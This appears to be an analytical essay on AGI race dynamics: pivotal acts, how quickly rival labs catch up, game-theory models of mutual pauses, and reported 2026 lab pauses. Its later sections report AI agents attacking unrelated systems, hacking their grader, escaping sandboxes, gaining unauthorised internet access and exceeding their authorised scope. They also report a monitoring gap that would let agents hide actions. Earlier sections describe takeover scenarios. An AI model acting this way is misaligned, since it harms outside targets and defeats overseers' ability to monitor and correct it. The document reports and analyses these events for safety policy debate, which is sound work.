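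On this view, the danger can fall year by year without anyone ever declaring it over. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 10% a year, humanity has only a 12% chance of surviving twenty years. If better defences instead halve the danger every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%, even though no single year's improvement is pivotal in the strict sense. The main disagreement is over whether the danger would fall this fast or rise as more people became able to build AGI.

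Christiano is optimistic partly because he expects AI to improve gradually. He argues that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other systems will have done slightly less impressive things, and will have either greatly advanced human research or killed people by more ordinary means. He also argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from weak systems will carry over to dangerous ones. Christiano agrees with him that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but thinks people can learn something useful beforehand.

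Christiano also compares the drastic act with its alternatives, which Yudkowsky mostly doesn't do. He says a lab with enough hard power to restrict everyone's computers could use it to dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see the lab as a threat to their existence. He says a person would need extreme confidence about the details of politics to prefer this route to ordinary influence on policy. He thinks a policy change on the necessary scale would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he puts its probability well above Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival.

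That comparison doesn't prove that policy will work. But Yudkowsky's low estimate of humanity's odds of survival already includes the risk that the AGI needed for a drastic act will kill everyone, so even a treaty with poor odds of success might be a better choice.

### Could defenders keep up?

In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes considers a future in which people keep control and AIs act as their helpers. He worries that sooner or later, by accident or on purpose, somebody may build an autonomous AGI that ruthlessly seeks power. He is "pretty strongly pessimistic" that people with AI helpers could defend themselves against it, and says this is probably his biggest single reason for not believing in that future. He adds that he isn't an expert on this and that reasonable people can disagree.

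Supervision puts the defenders at a disadvantage because a helper that waits for a person to understand and approve its decisions is slower than an AI that doesn't. Byrnes expects people who give their AIs more freedom to outcompete those who don't, so human control could quickly disappear. The helpers may not be able to have both close supervision and superhuman speed, but Byrnes complains that people imagine the supervision when someone asks whether the helpers are safe, and the speed when someone asks whether they are competitive.

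Byrnes thinks the defence would be much less desperate if friendly AIs could invent technology and improve themselves without people in the loop. But humans would then lose control of the future, which would depend on those AIs having good values. This is a problem for Christiano's reply, which needs AIs that are free enough to hold off the dangerous ones but still under somebody's control.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that even AGIs that obey their owners would spread until a disaster occurred, unless somebody carried out a pivotal act. Eventually, one owner would tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Better network security wouldn't be enough, because the AGI could set up self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, and keep developing weapons until one worked. Defenders would have to find every factory to stop it.

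Dangerous AIs might attack too early to succeed. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI might gamble on a small chance of success if it expects its developers to shut it down, or might misjudge its strength. Failed early attacks would give defenders the kind of warning that Christiano hopes for, but they would not help against an AI patient enough to wait.

Defensive work can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from an organisation that measures AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases of Firefox, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000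 each. Getting fixes to users sooner would help, but the result counts against the assumption that stronger AI will automatically favour defence.

Byrnes says that somebody must either prevent a ruthless AGI from being built or be able to defend against it, and he presumes that prevention would come through governance. His pessimism about defence is therefore a reason to stop builders early, but it doesn't settle who should stop them or how, so it doesn't make sabotage by a lab the obvious answer.

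### How quickly others have caught up

Nobody can yet test the forecast about five followers directly, because it starts when the first actor becomes able to destroy the world. The spread of less dangerous abilities is the best available guide. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025. Five other developers had reached that score by 20 April 2026.

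| Developer | First listed model to match GPT-5's score | Release date | Score and range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (the score to match) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 (150.8–161.4) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 (152.4–163.1) |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 (151.5–163.7) |
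| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 20 April 2026 | 150.2 (147.0–159.1) |

So five followers caught up in less than nine months, and the two years that Yudkowsky had allowed looks, if anything, too long. Z.ai, another Chinese company, missed GPT-5's score by less than a tenth of a point in April, but the ranges are wide enough that the exact order means little.

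His picture of ever weaker actors has held up less clearly. Google, Meta and Alibaba are among the richest companies in the world, and no home hobbyist has trained a rival to GPT-5. But hobbyists with suitable hardware can run models that others have published, such as Kimi K2.6, whose parameters are public.

Open-weight models like this one are the most direct measure of how quickly abilities spread beyond the leading labs. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. By October 2025 Epoch put the average lag at three months, and in May 2026 at four. The four-month lag equals 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle rather than a steady trend. One lab makes an advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out how and close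 the gap.

The average may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into seven or eight. Hacking is one of the abilities that matter most here. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking.

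Company leaders' estimates can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks don't necessarily measure hacking, so Amodei may still have been right. But a lead of a few months is common across all these measurements, and none comes near two years.

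### How many actors, and for how long?

Reaching a given level of capability also takes less computation over time, as point 4 predicts. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4 in 2023, yet it scores about 20 points higher. Less than six months after GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the estimated training computation. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and some of the reduction may come from copying the leaders instead of better algorithms. Even so, a treaty that banned training runs above a fixed size would allow more capable models every year. Its members would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research too, which is why Yudkowsky's exception requires both kinds of progress to stop.

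Running a finished model is even easier. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer GPUs matched the best available performance within a year. Once somebody has published a dangerous model, there is no small group left to persuade or attack, so an agreement would have to prevent publication.

Computing power is concentrated in a few companies, which is evidence against this view, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. OpenAI spent even more. If the first dangerous AGI takes that much money to build, only a handful of companies can build it, and stopping them would stop the most advanced work. But Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai and makes the GLM models, stayed within about half a year of the leaders in hacking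 with far less to spend than Anthropic.

If only the leaders stopped, a simple reading of the lag suggests that others would reach the same point in four to eight months. This is probably too pessimistic, because the followers' progress depends partly on the leaders' progress. Followers reverse-engineer the leaders' advances and train their own models on the leaders' output, a method called distillation. Without new advances to copy, they might slow down a good deal soon after catching up. They might also see a chance to win and spend more. Nobody has measured how they would respond, because the leaders have never stopped for long enough.

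The short lag makes a narrow agreement among today's leading labs less likely to work, but it also makes a drastic act less likely to work. The first lab to build AGI would have perhaps half a year to align it well enough to use against everyone else. The lab would then have to deal with at least five other developers in two countries, and with every copy of a capable model that people had already downloaded.

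## Could persuading the leaders of AGI labs be enough?

The short gap between developers limits what a deal among today's leaders could achieve, but a deal could still be worth seeking. A few people direct the leading labs, and they could order a pause this week without inventing anything. This attracted the June 2022 commenter, who wanted people to try many kinds of appeal and bargain before considering force. Talking first also takes little time and leaves nearly every other option open if it fails, whereas a failed attack would probably end all conversation.

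Persuaders have to stay on speaking terms with the people they hope to persuade. In the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, someone predicted that even if one group built a harmless AI, somebody at Facebook AI Research would eventually make a version that tried to raise Facebook's share price. Another commenter objected to casting that lab as the villain, saying that its staff were smart, well-meaning people, that the alignment community needed to be able to reach them, and that there was still some respect between the two groups.

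### What a conversation could change

A user on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why OpenAI and DeepMind, which had safety teams and so presumably expected some danger, did not hold back until alignment research caught up. Someone answered in *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones* that the labs' leaders believed, wrongly in the answerer's opinion, that the benefits outweighed the risk, and that they also feared losing the race to competitors who cared less about safety.

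A leader who thinks the danger is small needs evidence, such as a test in which a model deceives its developers. A leader who is already frightened but expects rivals to carry on needs some reason to trust that they will stop too, and won't gain much from more warnings about extinction. The Forum answer suggested that if the leading labs slowed down publicly, in a way that others could check, this might be enough to slow the whole field.

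Bargaining can also reduce what a lab would lose by pausing, so its leader might agree to pause without changing their opinion of the danger. A lab that pauses may lose customers, investors, and researchers who would rather work somewhere that is still building. Other labs could promise it a share of their later profits, or its investors could agree to wait longer for their returns.

### A game with two labs

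Suppose two equally capable labs must each choose whether to pause or race, and neither knows what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative and represent how good the leader making the choice thinks each outcome would be.

| This lab's choice | If the other lab pauses | If the other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race, before persuasion | 5 | 2 |
| Race, after persuasion about the danger | 3 | 2 |

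Before persuasion, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other lab does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other lab pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if the other lab races. So both labs race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and many people think the AI race is one. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's report for the research organisation RAND is titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Trust doesn't help in this version of the game, because a leader who is certain that the other lab will pause still does better by racing.

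Now suppose somebody convinces both leaders that winning the race is more dangerous than they had thought, so that racing against a lab that pauses is worth only 3. Each leader now does better to pause if the other pauses, but still does better to race if the other races. If a leader thinks the other lab will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. Pausing is therefore better if *p* is greater than two-thirds.

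Game theorists call this second version a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race between states a "trust dilemma" for similar reasons. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it makes great-power war and loss of control more likely, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate.

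A leader who has come to fear winning would probably value mutual racing less too. If that value drops from 2 to 1, the leader needs to be only 50% confident that the other lab will pause. If it drops below 0, the leader should pause even if the other lab is certain to race.

A contract could work even if nobody's beliefs changed. Suppose the original payoffs still apply, but each lab agrees to pay a fine worth 2 if it races, whatever the other does. Racing then yields 3 against a lab that pauses and 0 against one that races, so pausing is never the worse choice. Somebody would still have to catch any lab that raced and collect the fine.

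### How frightened must the leaders be?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the prisoner's dilemma to argue against it, and they warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers in such tables beyond their order. The order is enough to show whether racing is always the better choice, but the two-thirds threshold depends on the sizes of the numbers, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an estimate for real labs.

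An August 2026 post on LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a rule for when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. *W* is the value of winning safely and *D* is the harm of a catastrophe, both measured against a world in which nobody builds the AI. A side that races against a pausing rival gets *W* if it keeps control of its AI and suffers *D* if it doesn't. Pausing is therefore the better reply to a pause once the chance of losing control exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if the catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

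The post's author was answering Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who had claimed that mutual restraint makes sense only for people who put the chance of doom well above 50%. Ash worried that a rival might build the AI in secret and win, leaving the side that held back unable to retaliate. In the author's model, how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the threshold, because the threshold assumes the other side really is pausing. It does affect how sure each side wants to be that the other is pausing.

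By this rule, some lab leaders are already frightened enough. The post's author notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI says it is "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls it "probably non-negligible". A leader who puts the risk at 10% and thinks human extinction is at least nine times as bad as victory is good should prefer a mutual pause to winning alone. People who meet such a leader might do better to discuss how the other labs could prove they had stopped.

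A leader might not weigh things that way. One reader of the post pointed out that getting superintelligence quickly could let someone alive today live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The author agreed that lab CEOs may well think about this, though government officials probably don't. If the CEOs do, it should be much easier to persuade them to accept a pause of a year or two than one that might last beyond their lifetimes.

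*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about states, uses a more detailed model in which racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the preprint illustrates, its formulas imply that a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If losing control would be at least about 8.9 times as bad, the state should pause even if its rival races. The decision depends on whether the state trusts its rival to pause only between those two figures. Persuasion about the danger could in principle make that trust unnecessary, but it would take a lot of persuasion.

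In a case of the same model that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", a state that is well ahead pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and a weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. The same could happen with labs. Persuading only the leader might encourage the second-placed lab to race, so persuaders may need to spend as much effort on labs slightly behind as on the leader.

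### Would profit alone make labs slow down?

Leaders of companies may care mostly about money. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about money would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

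The outcome depends on how far the danger reduces the value of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh measure as an "effective hazard". Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing regardless is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while. Between these thresholds, racing and restraint are both stable, and the firms may end up with either.

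In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, in the range where both are stable. A leading firm that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival never stops racing, earns 0.3396 for every unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The leader therefore races, but the difference is less than 2%, so a fairly small side payment would reverse the decision. The numbers are invented, but they show how a firm can look determined to race when it is close to indifferent.

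Faster progress on safety and greater patience make restraint easier to sustain in this model. Any concern for people outside the company would also help, since the two firms count only their own lost profits. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly suggests that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race between states could create conditions for cooperation.

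### The five obstacles

The user who answered the commenter in June 2022 gave five reasons to expect talks to fail: the benefits of AI are large, many actors are competing for them, cheating is hard to detect, nobody knows where the dangerous lines are, and there may not be much time.

Large benefits make racing more attractive, but a lab that pauses doesn't necessarily lose them. If everybody pauses, the benefits arrive later. A lab loses them only if a rival takes them first, which worries Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 passage in which he argues that being months behind on AGI could mean being behind permanently, and that this would make an arms control agreement extremely unstable. An agreement to share the gains would reduce that fear. Similarly, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the room for a pause grows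 as the winner's advantage shrinks.

Checking compliance is harder. The user thought that the incentive to cheat would be enormous, and that there would probably be no agreement without a way to catch cheats. Inspectors might be able to verify a ban on making GPUs, but every chip company would oppose it and every relevant government would have to consent. Labs, like states, would have trouble checking on each other, because a lab can train a model in private for months before anyone else sees it.

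Fudenberg and Koh examine this delay in discovering cheating. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the agreed pace gains a larger lead the longer it goes undiscovered. If the danger is moderate, the agreement holds only if the delay is short enough, and outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten it. If the danger is high enough, the agreement holds however long the delay, because even a firm that could cheat undetected would not want to. Persuading leaders that the danger is high therefore also makes inspection less critical.

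The uncertainty about dangerous lines is a problem because two leaders can sincerely agree that AGI might kill everyone and still disagree about what to stop. One may think AGI is a long way off, while the other thinks that only certain kinds of research are a threat and that her own lab does not do them. The user expected any agreement between such people to be narrow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can see exactly how far safety knowledge has advanced, which no real lab can do. The labs could instead choose a cruder line that everybody can see, such as a steadily falling limit on the computing power for a single training run.

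In 2022, the user was very confident that dangerous AI was more than six years away, but warned that diplomacy can be slow, saying that countries took thirteen years after the discovery of the ozone hole to agree to ban CFCs, the chemicals responsible. The thirteen years actually run from 1974, when chemists first warned about CFCs, to 1987, when countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Scientists didn't report the hole until 1985, so agreement came only two years after the discovery, which strengthens the case for persuasion. A handful of companies could presumably move even faster, if only because they don't need parliaments to ratify their decisions.

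### Would everyone have to say yes?

The biggest obstacle to relying on a few conversations is the number of actors. Another participant in the same discussion said that the task was to uproot the entire field of AI research, and that telling DeepMind to cool it would not be enough.

Suppose, again for illustration, that an agreement needs six actors and persuaders have an 80% chance of convincing each one. If the six decide independently, the chance that all agree is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Roussel and colleagues model only two states and expect adding more would leave less room for a pause.

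Assuming independence may well be wrong here too, since lab leaders read the same research and watch each other closely. Suppose there is a 70% chance that some alarming piece of evidence appears. If it does, each leader agrees with probability 0.95, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.45. Each leader's overall chance of agreeing is still 80%, but the chance that all six agree is about 52%, twice what it would be if they decided independently, because the same evidence influences all of them. Leaders could also link their decisions deliberately, by signing a promise that takes effect only when everyone else has signed. That would help a leader who fears pausing alone, since signing early wouldn't bind them until the others had signed.

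Agreement can also be harder to reach when each lab's decision depends on what the others do. If five of six labs pause, the sixth has no active competitors and may gain more from racing than it would have before. And if the labs had promised to pause only if all of them signed, a single refusal would cancel the promise.

If persuading five of the six were enough, the chance of success under the original assumption of independence would rise from 26% to about 66%. Five might be enough if the sixth relies on copying the others' advances, or if the five can persuade its suppliers to stop selling it chips, but not if the sixth could build a dangerous AGI by itself, as Yudkowsky expects later entrants could.

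### How much failure would show that persuasion can't work?

How discouraging it is that earlier talks reportedly failed depends on how many attempts there were and how good they were.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the leaders are persuadable. If they are, each attempt has a 10% chance of working, and if they aren't, every attempt fails. After *n* failures, the chance that they are persuadable is 0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ). That is about 37% after five failures, about 11% after twenty, and less than one in ten thousand after a hundred. On these assumptions, nobody would need to wait for the hundreds of attempts that the commenter had in mind.

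But the result depends heavily on the quality of the attempts. If each has only a 1% chance of persuading a persuadable leader, twenty failures leave the figure at 45%, and a hundred leave it at 27%. We also learn less from similar attempts than from varied ones. Twenty letters that make the same argument to the same person will probably all fail for the same reason, and if they can only succeed or fail together, they count as a single attempt, which leaves the chance at 47%.

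In the game after persuasion, a leader who expects the other lab to race will refuse to pause alone, but would gladly pause if the other lab did. Refusing a unilateral pause is therefore almost no evidence about whether the lab would accept a joint one. A leader who refused before seeing a model deceive its developers might also answer differently afterwards.

Since meetings with lab leaders are often private, outsiders can't tell whether there have been five attempts at persuasion or five hundred. If the labs are still racing, outsiders can infer only that no attempt has fully succeeded.

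### When is force a last resort?

If twenty varied attempts have failed and the chance that leaders are persuadable is down to 11%, another ten attempts would have about a 7% chance of succeeding. The last-resort rule from just war theory can help in judging whether a chance like that rules out force. *The Condition of Last Resort* acknowledges in its abstract that how demanding the rule is depends on how one reads it.

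On the strictest reading, force is permissible only when nothing else has any chance of working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* points out that this is rarely true, because other options always have some chance of success. Someone could always propose one more meeting, so this reading would in effect ban force. The milder reading, which Aloyo finds more plausible, counts only options with a reasonable chance of success. People trying to persuade the labs' leaders could pursue many of these at once, so following the rule need not take long.

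What counts as a reasonable chance depends on the alternative, as it did for Lazar's defender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, less harmful diplomacy rules out war if it is at least as likely to avert the threat. If diplomacy is less likely to succeed, it still rules out war when the reduction in harm is large enough to oblige people to accept the lower odds. *Proportionality and Necessity* similarly treats last resort as a form of the general rule against unnecessary harm.

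So a 7% chance of persuading the leaders would be enough to rule out a drastic act that had a 5% chance of working. If the act had a 30% chance of working, the answer would depend on how much harm it did and to whom.

People tend to overestimate what force can achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says of wars begun before an enemy is ready to attack that people "almost always overestimate the likelihood of success from military means" and overlook the unintended consequences. Sabotaging a lab before it had built anything dangerous would be an attack of this sort. The comparison with persuasion is also uneven, because every failed conversation lowers estimates of persuasion's chances, while nobody has yet tried a drastic act, so its supporters have had no failures to learn from.

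## What has happened when lab leaders were asked to slow down?

Nobody has tried a drastic act, but people have publicly asked AGI labs to slow down since at least 2023. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic began to say they agreed, and both companies stopped some of their work for days or weeks. Their reasons for pausing matter as much as the pauses. A lab may pause because somebody has convinced its leaders that AI could kill everyone, or because its software has just broken into another company's computers. The second reason can stop applying once engineers have fixed the fault.

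### Promises and requests before 2026

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The details would be worked out case by case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would be leaving the race voluntarily, which makes this one of the mildest alternatives to a pivotal act. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, so a lab that thinks its rivals' plans are bad never has to act on such a promise. OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on its own.

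The first large public request came in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to include all the key developers and be verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

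No major lab announced a pause. That April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but in the same remarks he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. Musk launched xAI, a competitor, the same year.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since explained, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), why he thinks the 2023 request made little sense. He writes that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. In his view, models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models would teach researchers a great deal. If the weakness of the models really was his reason in 2023, his refusal then is poor evidence of how he would answer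 now. But that reason is also convenient for someone who spent the next three years building more powerful models, and outsiders can't check whether it was his real one.

### A weaker pledge and a cautious letter

The first notable change of 2026 came in February, when Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to particular safeguards as its models grow more capable. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, in effect regardless of what rivals did. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

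On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signers at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

The signers asked for rather little. According to Fortune (2026), they said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, strongly supports the request but describes it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as preparing for future coordination without changing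 the current pace.

So the signers included some of the people the June 2022 commenter wanted to reach, and they addressed their request to Washington. Signing such a letter doesn't require a chief executive to give up anything that week. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that AI might soon need a slowdown but that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

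Leaders in a stag hunt would talk like this, because each would gladly pause if the others did. Leaders in a prisoner's dilemma would too, because they lose nothing by calling for a general slowdown while everyone is still racing. To tell the two situations apart, we have to look at what the labs gave up.

Some of the labs' concessions were involuntary. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Those delays are evidence of what governments can do, but they don't show whether anyone had persuaded a lab's leaders to slow down.

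### What the labs stopped after the break-ins

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In Amodei's summary, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Amodei describes these break-ins as similar but less severe.

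Both companies then stopped some of their work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where engineers test it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, added that the company was slowing releases as well as development. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a narrower pause. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until late August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports comparable steps.

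OpenAI paused again in September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

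| Lab and month | What it stopped | For how long | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models headed for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning, and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks for the training | Break-ins at three organisations |
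| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A model's unauthorised internet access |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

At the end of September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

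An ordinary company could have done most of this without any fear of human extinction. A bank would also switch off software that was robbing other banks, if only because of the lawsuits. A model that ignores the limits of its task is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI treated the September pause as a repair job. It had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. By the company's account in The Tribune, they escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Engineers fixed the flaws and training resumed.

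Even so, the pauses count against the view that these companies will never stop. OpenAI claims that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, though it has given no figure. Critch had hoped that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would prompt governments to act, but it was accidents that led the labs to pause. The attack on Hugging Face did more to persuade them than any conversation known to outsiders, and OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted only 25 days in total.

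The repairs may also have been incomplete. The Straits Times reports that on 22 October, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

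### Amodei's call and his rivals' answers

On 12 September Amodei, the head of a leading lab, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

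He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

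Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

Altman answered the same day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and saying that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and offered Meta's own delay as an example of what a company could do by itself, according to ETV Bharat's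 *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, presents these answers as growing support for a global slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* is more careful, noting that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan. Altman did promise, in less than a day, to match another lab's offer to let inspectors in. This is the clearest case in the record of one lab's restraint drawing a matching offer from another, but neither Altman nor Musk had promised to build anything more slowly.

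Amodei's reasons for making the call are open to dispute. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto notes that some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy, while others thought its proposal didn't go nearly far enough. Staff may have influenced him. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that the essay followed the departure of Anthropic researchers who had spoken publicly about existential threats. The order of events doesn't prove that the researchers changed his mind, but employees can reach a chief executive every day and, if he ignores them, can punish him by quitting.

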